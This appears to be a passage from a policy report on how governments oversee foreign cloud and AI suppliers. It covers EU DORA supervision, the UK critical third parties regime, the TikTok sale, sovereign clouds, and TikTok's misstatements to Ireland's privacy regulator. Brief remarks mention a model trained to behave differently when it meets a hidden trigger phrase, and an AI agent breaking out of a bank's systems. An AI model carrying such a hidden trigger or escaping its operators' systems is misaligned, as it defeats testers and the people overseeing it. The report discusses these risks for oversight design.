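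A smaller country would find it harder to enforce inspection because its market is worth less to developers. Chinese companies wanted American capital badly enough to press their government to allow inspections, yet five of the largest still left American exchanges. If Kenya demanded the right to inspect a model's internal records, a developer would probably withdraw and lose very little. The EU's market is large enough to make such demands, as its AI Act does. Smaller states could demand access together or share inspections, as medicines regulators already do. The FDA relies on European authorities' inspections of many plants, and Australia's regulator accepts reports from foreign counterparts it trusts, so one inspection can serve several regulators. A developer would have more reason to accept an examiner acting for ten countries, because refusing would shut it out of all ten markets.

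Governments would also do better to ask for access early. The FDA can withhold approval of a new drug until it is satisfied with the factory, and the manufacturer loses sales in the meantime. Once hospitals rely on the drug, a ban also hurts patients, which is why the exemptions were made. Most countries don't require approval before an AI model goes on sale, so a government usually starts to think about access when its banks and hospitals already depend on the model. Public contracts give it an earlier chance, because a ministry can ask for inspection rights before it signs.

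## European financial supervisors and American cloud providers

A bank needs a licence, and the authority that grants it can tell the bank which suppliers to avoid. The European Union uses this power to supervise American technology companies. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial supervisors can question and inspect the cloud companies that banks rely on, and penalise them for refusing. As a last resort, they can order banks to stop using a cloud service.

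DORA sets general rules on computer failures and security for banks, insurers, payment companies, investment firms and most other financial businesses. It was not written for AI. In 2025 these businesses reported 3,383 major computer incidents, and about 29 percent began with a failure at an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. If a large cloud company failed, many banks would lose services at once, but few banks are important enough customers to demand an inspection of its data centres on their own.

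### How supervisors decide which suppliers are critical

Financial firms must keep a register of all their contracts for digital services. Three EU bodies, together called the European Supervisory Authorities, collect the registers. They are the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and for securities markets (ESMA). With the national supervisors, they judge suppliers on four criteria:

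- how badly a failure would disrupt financial services, given the number and size of the firms that the supplier serves
- whether systemically important banks rely on it
- whether firms need it for critical functions, directly or through a subcontractor
- how hard it would be to replace

A supplier that meets the criteria has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first 19 designations on 18 November 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, Bloomberg and Kyndryl. It also includes European companies such as SAP, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral or any other company known mainly for its AI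 models.

Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, and according to PwC Legal (2026) the EBA fills this role for all 19. A team drawn from the three authorities and national supervisors examines each company, which pays fees to cover the cost.

### Questions, inspections and recommendations

According to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the overseer can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A supplier may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. It must reply to a formal decision, though it can appeal to the authorities' Board of Appeal and ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision. Either kind of request can cover contracts, security audits, incident reports and details of subcontractors.

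The overseer can also open an investigation, in which its staff can read and copy records, summon the supplier's representatives to explain them, and interview anyone else who agrees. In an inspection, they can enter business premises and seal rooms or records. They normally give notice, but they can arrive unannounced in an emergency or if notice would defeat the inspection's purpose. The EU's AI Office has no right to enter a developer's offices.

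Within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection, the overseer sends the supplier recommendations, which might concern security updates, encryption, contract terms or subcontracting. The overseer can recommend that a supplier not hand critical work to a subcontractor outside the EU if doing so would pose a clear and serious risk to financial stability or to financial firms. The supplier first has 30 days to show how a recommendation would affect customers outside finance. After receiving the final version, it has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why not. If it doesn't answer, or gives an inadequate explanation, the overseer must normally name it publicly.

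The recommendations aren't binding, and the overseer cannot fine a supplier for ignoring them. But it can impose penalty payments on a supplier that refuses to provide information, obstructs an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it has done about the recommendations.

### What a refusal costs

After telling a supplier what it must do, the overseer has to give it at least 30 days to comply. If the supplier still has not complied, the overseer has to impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, for up to six months.

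A supplier with a turnover of €100 billion takes in about €274 million a day, so the penalty can be up to €2.74 million a day. If the supplier does not comply for the full six months, it could owe up to about €500 million, or half a percent of a year's turnover. Under the AI Act, a developer of the same size could face a fine of €3 billion.

The sum could be far smaller, because the Act refers to the supplier's turnover and does not mention its corporate group. Several designated companies are European subsidiaries, and one might argue that only its own sales count. If those sales were €10 billion, the maximum would be about €50 million over six months, which a parent company might willingly pay to keep inspectors out.

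The penalty payments are also a poor way to punish lies. A supplier is responsible for incorrect or misleading answers, but the Act's oversight rules set no one-off fine for them. The daily payments are meant to make suppliers comply, so a company that is caught and quickly corrects its answer may pay nothing. The AI Act is stricter, since the Commission can fine a developer even for a careless answer.

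### Telling the banks to leave

The stronger threat to suppliers comes through their customers. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, the banks' own supervisors tell the banks about the risk, which they must take into account. A supervisor that thinks a bank has not done enough can warn it that an order may follow within 60 days. The order can require the bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the supplier fixes the problem. If necessary, the supervisor can make the bank end the contract.

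A supplier that refuses an inspection runs a similar risk, and the overseer must warn it that supervisors may require banks to end their contracts with it. Supervisors can do this without any power over a company in Seattle, because they give the order to a bank in Frankfurt that could lose its licence for disobeying.

Acting through regulated customers also avoids many of the problems of a national block. A person can get around a blocked website with a virtual private network, but a bank can't secretly move its payment system onto a banned cloud, because it has auditors and must report its contracts. The bank must also still follow the rules if the supplier moves its servers or headquarters to another country.

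However, about seven months pass between the end of an inspection and an order if the recommendations take three months and the supplier and the bank's supervisor each use their full 60 days. The supervisor must then give the bank time to adjust its contracts and move elsewhere. By comparison, Anthropic had to switch off two models within hours of the American order in June 2026.

Supervisors also have good reason not to use the power. Moving a large bank's systems to another cloud can take years, and an order to many banks at once could cause the disruption that DORA is supposed to prevent. DORA therefore tells supervisors to consider whether a suspension would endanger a bank's operations. American drug regulators exempt essential medicines from import bans for the same reason. A supplier's leaders probably know that an order to abandon the whole service is unlikely. But supervisors could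 credibly threaten to stop banks from using one part of a service, or from moving anything new to it, and DORA allows partial suspensions.

### Inspecting a data centre in America

Under Article 31, financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated critical. For suppliers on the first list, the deadline was November 2026. This probably caused little trouble, as companies the size of IBM have had European subsidiaries for decades. The overseer can visit the subsidiary's premises and collect penalties from its assets. But Article 31 sets no requirements for the subsidiary's staff or access to systems, so the people and records that an inspector needs may be in the United States.

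The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if it cannot do its job through the subsidiary or at premises in Europe. Article 36 then sets four conditions:

- The overseer considers the inspection necessary.
- The inspection directly concerns services to financial firms in the EU.
- The supplier consents.
- The overseer has notified the relevant foreign authority, which has not objected.

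The inspectors also have fewer powers abroad. They may enter premises, copy records and interview people who agree to talk, but they may not seal rooms or summon managers. DORA therefore stays within the territorial limit on enforcement, and both the company and its home state can block a visit.

Vetoing an inspection has modest consequences. The overseer can still use the facts and documents it has, and its recommendations must take into account its inability to inspect. If it cannot inspect a data centre, for example, it could recommend that the supplier serve European banks from somewhere else. American audit inspectors had much more leverage against a Chinese veto because a law required a trading ban after repeated refusals.

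Before making a cooperation agreement with a foreign authority, the three European bodies check that the authority protects confidential information as strictly as EU law requires. EIOPA's list of completed checks includes only British authorities. Without an American agreement, the European bodies would have to ask the company and the US government each time they wanted to visit a data centre in Virginia.

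### The first year of oversight

The supervisors had planned their first examinations for 2026, the first full cycle of oversight. Outsiders can't easily tell how many took place. The Act requires the overseer to publish penalties and the names of suppliers that respond badly to recommendations, with some exceptions, but a supplier that cooperates can be inspected without the public hearing about it.

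*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities' statement of 31 July, is the clearest account of their work on AI. The supervisors had asked some of the critical suppliers how they identify and reduce the risks from frontier AI models, which can find and exploit software flaws quickly. The answers influenced the oversight plan for 2027, when examinations are expected to cover these threats. The statement is mostly about attackers who use AI against banks, with much less on banks that depend on somebody else's model.

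The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published its priorities for 2027 to 2029 on 19 November. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, they include a targeted review of how much banks depend on cloud companies and whether the banks could keep working if one of those companies failed.

### The British version

Britain's regime rests on a 2023 law and works in much the same way. The Treasury chooses the "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them together. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Three cover the same Irish and Luxembourg subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the EU's list, and the fourth covers Oracle's British company. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three payment and software firms (Wraight,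 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers named | 19, in November 2025 | 9, in July and November 2026 |
| Scope | Mainly services that support financial firms' critical functions | Only systemic services to the financial sector |
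| Main tool | Recommendations that the supplier may reject with reasons | Rules that the regulators set and enforce |
| Cost of oversight | Suppliers pay fees | Regulators are consulting on how to recover it |

The most important difference between the British and EU rules is that British regulators can make rules for a critical supplier and enforce them, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. In the EU, a cloud company that disagrees with a recommendation can explain why and wait to see whether supervisors will act against its customers. British rules require critical suppliers to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The consultation on recovering the cost of this oversight runs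 until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

The UK and EU regimes each took about three years to get from legislation to their first designations. On 14 January 2026, UK and EU regulators signed an agreement to share information and coordinate their oversight, including during incidents (the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) outlines the terms). This makes sense when they supervise the same subsidiaries, and it should make it harder for a supplier to tell them different things.

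### AI models that banks reach through a cloud

Banks rely heavily on other companies' AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53 percent of high-materiality systems at British financial firms, roughly those whose failure would matter most (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Suppose a bank in Madrid uses one of Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud to check loan applications. Amazon's European company is a critical supplier, and an inspection can cover every system it uses to serve financial firms. The overseer could therefore ask how Amazon keeps one bank's data apart from another's, who can change the model, and what happens if Anthropic withdraws it. It could also ask about Anthropic as a subcontractor and make recommendations about the arrangement.

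The overseer would struggle to go further and test the model for dangerous capabilities, because its task is to assess the risks that a supplier poses to financial firms, such as outages, security failures and poor incident handling. That task does not cover whether the model would help a criminal attack a hospital, unless the same ability threatens the bank. It could cover the risk of an agent breaking out of the bank's own systems, and after the incidents of summer 2026 an overseer could reasonably ask what would prevent that.

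Supervisors could also designate a developer directly, because the criteria count banks that rely on a supplier through another company's service. The developer would then need an EU subsidiary and have to accept inspections of its European offices. The criterion most likely to prevent designation is how hard the supplier is to replace. A bank can often switch language models much more easily than cloud providers, although switching gets harder as it builds more software around a particular model. In Britain, parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate critical AI and cloud suppliers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that after the first four designations, the committee added that the government might need to name specific AI firms as the use of AI grows.

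Even without a designation, a developer that sells to banks must accept some of DORA's requirements in its contracts. A bank that uses a model for a critical function must secure "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for itself and its supervisor. The contract must also state where the supplier processes data and how the bank can leave. The July statement puts no new duties on model suppliers, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, an article by lawyers who act for such suppliers, tells them to expect closer questions from banks. The audit right may be weaker in practice, because the parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the supplier's other customers. A developer would probably offer an outside auditor's report before it gave a bank access to its weights.

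DORA may be most useful when a foreign government turns off a model. It requires banks to identify alternatives to suppliers of critical services and to have contingency plans. When Fable 5 went offline, a bank that had followed these rules would at least have known which of its systems used the model and what to run instead.

### Copying the method for hospitals and ministries

Finance suits this approach unusually well. Banks can lose their licences, supervisors already inspect them, and cloud companies don't want to lose the banks' combined business. Other sectors have some of these features.

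Hospitals could copy the register of contracts first, since it is cheap and would show which suppliers many of them share. Few health ministries could say today which hospitals would lose a service if a given AI model went offline. Ordering a hospital to drop a supplier would be harder, because many hospitals have old systems, little money and few technical staff, and moving patient records can be dangerous. The authority would need to pay for a replacement or use its power only on new purchases.

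Governments can control their own ministries without a licence by writing inspection and exit rights into public contracts. But the government would then be supervising itself, and a ministry that wants to keep a convenient service has little reason to report its faults. A national auditor or a cybersecurity agency should therefore be able to recommend suspension independently.

Hospitals and ministries may already benefit indirectly, because they use many of the same clouds as the banks. DORA requires overseers to try to avoid disrupting a supplier's customers outside finance. That protects hospitals, but it gives a cloud company an argument against any demanding recommendation.

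Most countries have a central bank that supervises lenders, so even a small state could require registers, audit rights and exit plans. The Emirati central bank's guidance on outside AI suppliers is a step in this direction. Overseeing the cloud companies themselves would be harder for a state with a small market. It could ask the European or British teams to share their findings, but it would first have to convince them that it can keep the information confidential.

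### Making cloud companies check customers and cut off models

Some proposals would make cloud companies act for the regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposed "know your customer" rules, like those banks follow, under which a cloud company would verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, who owns the customer and what the computing is for. A 2023 US executive order set identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

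Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of what they would need to recognise AI training, including the type of chips, the hours used and the power drawn. In one study that Ansari cites, software used such signals to recognise training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when a customer disguises the training. Under another proposal, the company would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

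Ansari's main objection is that a customer refused by one company can divide the work among several, or go to a cloud in another jurisdiction. No single company sees all of the customer's work, and none sees what customers run on their own computers. To catch such a customer, cloud companies would have to share information with each other or with a regulator, and countries would have to adopt similar rules. Know-your-customer rules are therefore likely to work better against careless customers than against a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group.

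A regulator's order to cut off a model would work better against a closed model than an open-weight one. A closed model such as Fable 5 is available only from its developer and a few large clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have European subsidiaries that DORA's overseers already supervise, so an EU order to those three companies and the developer could stop most use of a closed model in Europe. With an open-weight model, a customer who loses access on one cloud can download the weights and rent machines from a company in another country the same day.

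DORA does not let a regulator order cloud companies to stop serving a model in its territory, since its last resort is an instruction to banks. Adding this power to a law about keeping services running would be awkward, because the same overseer would have to protect banks from sudden outages and be able to cause them. A separate law could grant the power, with notice for hospitals and banks where the danger allows it, and a quick appeal to a court. It should protect companies that obey in good faith and penalise only those that ignore an order. Otherwise, companies would have reason to cut off any customer who looked suspicious, and the customer might never learn why.

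## Bringing the system under local control: TikTok in the United States and sovereign clouds

The United States already has a law that forbids cloud companies from serving a foreign company's product, though Congress wrote it for TikTok, not for a chatbot. ByteDance, a Beijing company, created TikTok and owned all of it until January 2026. The app's recommendation algorithm learns from what each user watches and picks the next video. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the algorithm to influence Americans, or obtain their data from ByteDance. Congress wanted to move the American service to new owners, not simply to shut the app down. Governments elsewhere are taking a gentler approach by paying American technology companies to run cloud and AI services under local control.

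### A ban aimed at app stores and hosting companies

President Joe Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024. It forbids anyone to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States while ByteDance controls it, so the duty falls on app stores and the companies that host the service. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users, according to a court filing, *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Ballou, 2026). Courts could hardly collect that much, but no app store would risk the penalty for another company's product. Congress could therefore stop the service without any power over ByteDance's managers in Beijing.

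ByteDance could lift the ban through a "qualified divestiture". Under the test in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, the President must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. A foreign stake of less than 20 percent does not count as control. The deadline was 19 January 2025, and the President could extend it once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

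ByteDance argued that the law violated the right to free speech. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The justices relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' personal data, and called the law a "conditional ban" because TikTok could keep operating if a sale ended China's control. They did not decide whether the fear of content manipulation would have justified the law by itself. The same reasoning could support an American law against a foreign chatbot that sent users' conversations abroad. A law aimed at a model's capabilities or output would need a different justification.

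### Why the deadline passed unenforced

TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Donald Trump, who was to take office two days later, promised an extension, and the service was back the next day. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Four more extensions followed, the last running into January 2026. Ballou, who represents two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former employee in a lawsuit against the government, says none of the five came with the certification the law required.

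Apple and Google were slower than TikTok to trust the promise, and the app did not return to their stores until 13 February. Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* recalls reports that the two companies were still worried about liability. They had reason to be, since a later administration might have sued them for the $5,000 per user. The Justice Department addressed this by letter, telling Apple that the company had broken no law and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. When the government released the letters, the journalist Charlie Savage reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, T-Mobile and other companies that help TikTok run had also received them.

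Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argues that the letters rest on a theory that a president can set aside Congress's foreign-affairs laws whenever they are inconvenient. The President also had political reasons. About a third of Americans say they have used TikTok, and Trump often boasts of his popularity on the app. The threat to the app stores had worked within hours, far better than Berlin managed with DeepSeek, but the government then stopped using it.

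### Who runs TikTok in America now

The new owner, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began operating on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. Oracle, Silver Lake (a private-equity firm) and MGX (an investment fund in Abu Dhabi) own 15 percent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit, and smaller investors own the rest.

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture's own announcement, sets out the terms. The venture keeps American users' data in Oracle's cloud and decides what content to remove. It will also "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American data.

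ByteDance still owns the algorithm, and the venture uses it under a licence. Tech Policy Press notes that the venture therefore cannot pass it on to anyone else. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance controls, runs advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, and manages the link between the American app and the rest of the world. Its chief executive, Shou Chew, holds one of the seven seats on the venture's board. In a March 2026 filing, Ballou's clients also allege that ByteDance staff still request and receive aggregated data about American users, and that the two companies share software and personnel. No court had tested these claims at the time.

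The deal also needed the Chinese government's approval. Beijing has controlled exports of recommendation algorithms since 2020, which may be why ByteDance licensed TikTok's algorithm instead of selling it. Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for approving the deal. As with the audits of Chinese companies, the United States got only what the Chinese government allowed.

The licence is hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm. The President decided that it complies, and the law leaves that decision to him. One question in Ballou's lawsuit is whether the courts will review his decision. The government has said it will ask the court to dismiss the suit.

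### Whether Oracle's inspection is independent

Oracle, as "Trusted Security Partner", continually helps the venture review and validate the app's source code. The idea goes back to Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 offer to store American data with Oracle, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code. Fortune (2026) finds that the venture largely follows that offer, which Congress had thought inadequate, and that the main difference is who owns the business. The venture may also differ in not having officials examine the code, since the announcement mentions Oracle, outside auditors and transparency reports but no official who would do so.

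Oracle's conflicts of interest make it a poor choice as the only code reviewer. It owns 15 percent of the company it inspects, one of its executives sits on the board, and it hosts the data as a supplier. If it found a hidden instruction in the algorithm, publishing the discovery would lower the value of its own investment. The venture's outside cybersecurity auditors have no reported stake in it, but the venture hires them. Before the sale, TikTok's American data unit had named two firms, HaystackID and OnDefend, as "Independent Security Inspectors", according to a press release on the legal directory Chambers. By contrast, American audit inspectors in Hong Kong worked for a public body and chose which files to inspect. The announcement gives no public body that role at TikTok.

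Even a neutral inspector would struggle with the amount of code. In a letter to the venture, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who opposed the law, cites a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code. Oracle had estimated that reviewing them would take three years. The official also doubted that reviewers could distinguish ordinary commercial ranking from ranking meant to influence people, because both involve adjusting the same kinds of settings.

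Updates make this worse. Markey imagines ByteDance sending a harmful change labelled as an urgent security fix. The venture would have to release it without review or leave users exposed while Oracle reviewed it.

Retraining could remove some of the bias that a code review misses. A recommendation system consists of code and of numbers learned from data, and much of its behaviour depends on the numbers. Training a new model from scratch would remove any bias hidden in the old numbers, but some might survive if the venture only continued training the existing model on American data. In both cases, ByteDance's code could still determine what the system learns to favour. Markey asked which models the venture would retrain, on what data and by when. He wrote that, four months after the sale, it had disclosed little about any of this.

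The government seems to have accepted much less. Congress had banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022, and the White House wanted to know whether the ban still applied. On 3 February 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it would not if the facts showed that the old risks were gone. The venture's general counsel wrote a letter on 6 March describing its safeguards, and four days later the office advised that TikTok no longer posed such a risk. Its published July opinion relies on that letter for nearly every fact about how the venture protects data. In August the White House budget director lifted the ban (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The government had the time and legal authority to ask for more than the company's own account, though the office may well be right that American investors control the venture.

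### Which powers the United States gained

The US government already had the authority to halt TikTok through the app stores, and the sale made that authority easier to use. An American company with American managers now operates the app, so the government can order it to stop without threatening Apple. Independent access improved a little, because the data and code are on servers in the United States, where officials with a warrant could reach them. But a private company does the routine inspections, and ByteDance still writes at least some of the software.

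The third power also grew, because American prosecutors can now reach the people responsible for the app. But if ByteDance hides something from those people, they can truthfully say they did not know about it.

The process took 21 months from the signing of the law. American users lost the app for less than a day, but the government ignored the law for a year, which damaged it and may lead companies to take the next deadline less seriously. Ballou's clients allege that the buyers paid too little and that the President turned down an offer $6 billion higher. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of China, wants Congress to examine the licence because Chinese law still obliges ByteDance to help Beijing's intelligence services.

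Few other states could force such a sale, which required a market that ByteDance badly wanted to keep and control over the companies that run the world's main app stores. An AI developer would also have more to lose than ByteDance did, because a local company would need the model's weights to run it independently. The developer's home state might forbid exporting them, as the American order of June 2026 did with two Anthropic models.

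### Renting a cloud under local control

Most governments cannot force a sale, but they can choose what to buy. A "sovereign cloud" is a service that runs a foreign provider's technology in local data centres, under some local control. The market is large. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and smaller firms sell under this label. They relied on public announcements, so they could compare the companies' promises but not how well the controls work. Their institute at Stanford University has received money from four of the five named companies, and one co-author is a consultant to Google, though their conclusions are not flattering to the companies.

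In the simplest offer, the American company still owns and runs the data centres, and adds software that keeps the customer's data in the country. In Microsoft's version, customers can hold their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. But a model can't work on encrypted text, so the data must be decrypted during processing. Special chips can shield it during that time, but the customer then has to trust the maker of the chips and the company that set them up.

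Even with these measures, an American provider is still subject to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel it to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded. His answer is more useful than marketing material because a false answer under oath would have been a crime in France.

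A supplier can also cut off a customer. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had not stopped or suspended its services to the court. The company also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

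Both versions can be true, since the court kept its service while one official lost his. It remains unclear who switched off his account and whether Microsoft left the court any choice. The answer matters less to a ministry than to Microsoft's reputation, because either way a foreign official lost his email as a result of American sanctions.

Microsoft and Amazon have since promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the software controls do not remove American jurisdiction. A promise to sue would not keep a service running in the first days if the company obeyed the order at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

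### Putting a local company in charge

In a second type of offer, a local company runs the cloud on American technology and controls who can log in as an administrator. France has two such clouds, S3NS and Bleu. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's software. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Both were designed to meet SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud-security standard, which requires data to stay under European law. An American warrant served on Google should then fail, because Google does not hold the data.

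Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a weaker form of local control. It is separate from Amazon's other systems, and only staff living in the EU operate it. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so American authorities could still press the parent company.

A local operator gives the state someone to regulate. French officials can inspect S3NS, demand its logs, order it to stop and punish it for lying. They gain much less control over a foreign model that runs on S3NS, because the developer still decides how the model is built. S3NS also needs Google's updates. If Washington forbade Google to supply them, the service would probably keep running for a while, but with security holes that nobody could fix.

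The third type, a disconnected or "air-gapped" cloud, runs on machines in the customer's own building or another secure site, with no link to the provider's network and sometimes none to the internet. The provider therefore cannot turn it off remotely. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell such systems, mainly for defence and intelligence work. However, Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. They also cite a think tank's warning that many European defence agencies remain exposed because they depend heavily on American suppliers.

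The owner of an isolated machine may still be unable to examine the model running on it. Sellers of closed models have a strong incentive to encrypt the weights, so that buyers can query the model but cannot copy or alter it. A ministry could test such a model for as long as it liked without outsiders watching, which is better than testing through an API. But unless the contract allowed it, the ministry could not train away the model's refusals to see what it would do without them.

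OpenAI's programme for governments shows the same limit. It had 18 partnerships in June 2026, about half linked to plans for data centres that would run OpenAI's models inside the partner country. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, partners can adapt the models to local languages and needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI can also shelve a project, as it did with its planned data centre in Britain.

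### Running an open-weight model at home

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines controls nearly everything it can see. It can stop using the model at once, record every question and answer, and test the model with its safeguards removed. It can also keep the same version for years, so the results of a test in March still apply to the model in use in December.

The weights do not show how the developer trained the model, what data the developer used, which tests went badly, or why the model answers as it does. A developer could train a model to behave differently when it meets a rare phrase, and testers who never try that phrase would not notice. TikTok's inspectors could similarly miss a change to the feed that might happen only before an election.

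A copy of the weights also does not guarantee updates. The developer may stop publishing its best models or change the licence, leaving the government with an ageing model that it can train further if it has the staff. The copy gives a state no new way to punish the developer for false claims, although tests on the weights might provide evidence for a case under another law.

The table compares the four arrangements. Each gives the state power over its own use of the system and other buyers' use of it, but does not affect citizens who open a foreign chatbot on their phones.

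| Arrangement | What the buyer controls | Halt | Independent access | Punishing false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider runs a local data centre | Where data is kept, sometimes the keys | Buyer can stop using it, but so can the provider or its home state | Little more than any customer | Claims under the contract |
| Local partner runs it | Administrators and logs as well | State can order the partner to stop | Records of use, but not the model's weights | Strong against the partner, weak against the developer |
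| Disconnected machines | Hardware, network and staff | Buyer alone | Private testing, often with sealed weights | Claims under the contract |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Everything except training and updates | Buyer alone, for its own copies | Full tests on the weights | None gained |

For a government that fears another shutdown like that of June 2026, the main advantage of the arrangements in the last two rows is that nobody else can halt the service. But this creates a risk for everyone else, because if the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't withdraw it from a sealed government computer and may not even know that it is running there.

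### What local control costs

Meinhardt and colleagues write that sovereign versions cost more than ordinary cloud services and are harder to run, though they give no prices. The buyer also has less freedom to switch suppliers. Software written for Nvidia's chips, for example, needs extensive rewriting before it runs on a rival's. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, one of Meinhardt's co-authors, compares the problem to changing cable companies, except that a country would be moving its whole AI infrastructure.

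Critics call many of these offers "sovereignty washing", because the buyer depends on the same companies under a new contract. Most local alternatives still use Nvidia's chips, an American cloud partner or a model that a foreign laboratory trained. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because American export controls delayed the chips. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report by two think tanks whose donors include large technology companies, concludes that almost no country can control every layer of AI. It warns that governments may spend heavily on systems that are worse than foreign ones and go unused.

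The critics are right about the "sovereign" label, but a ministry doesn't need complete independence to be better off. It could run everyday work on an ordinary cloud, put sensitive records with a local operator, and keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines for the services it must keep running. That model is useful only if staff practise switching to it. Before paying extra for a sovereign cloud, the ministry should ask the seller Carniaux's question in writing, and also what would still work a month after the supplier stopped sending updates.

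## Penalties for false statements: TikTok in Ireland and frontier AI laws in California and New York

Microsoft's French executive answered the Senate under oath, but companies mostly answer foreign regulators by letter, and a regulator that cannot see their systems has little to check the letters against. For more than three years TikTok told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it kept no European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that some had been there. Three weeks later the DPC fined TikTok €530 million, but none of the fine was for the false answer.

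### How the error came to light

The DPC opened its inquiry in September 2021, after learning from TikTok that staff in China could open European users' data stored elsewhere. Under the GDPR, a company may transfer personal data to a country like China only if the data stays as well protected as it would be in the EU. Remote access counts as a transfer. TikTok maintained throughout the inquiry that staff in China only accessed the data remotely.

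According to the Data Protection Commission's full decision, *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), TikTok's Irish company learned on 19 February 2025 that some European data was stored in China. Two days later the DPC sent its draft decision, which dealt only with remote access, to the other European privacy authorities, who had four weeks to object. On 14 March TikTok asked the DPC to withdraw the draft. On 21 March, the last day for objections, TikTok wrote that some of its earlier statements about data transfers would need correcting, but gave no details.

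TikTok moved the data to Singapore that same day and deleted it from the Chinese servers on 26 March. The DPC received the details on 9 April, 49 days after TikTok learned of the problem and two weeks after the deletion. The DPC had to reconstruct events from TikTok's own account.

TikTok has said that the problem arose in "limited cases", that its own monitoring found the data, and that it investigated promptly. Nobody has shown that anyone at TikTok lied, and the company may well have believed its answers until February. The delay in telling the DPC is harder to excuse. A company needs time to check the facts, but a one-line warning on 20 February would have let the DPC hold back its draft.

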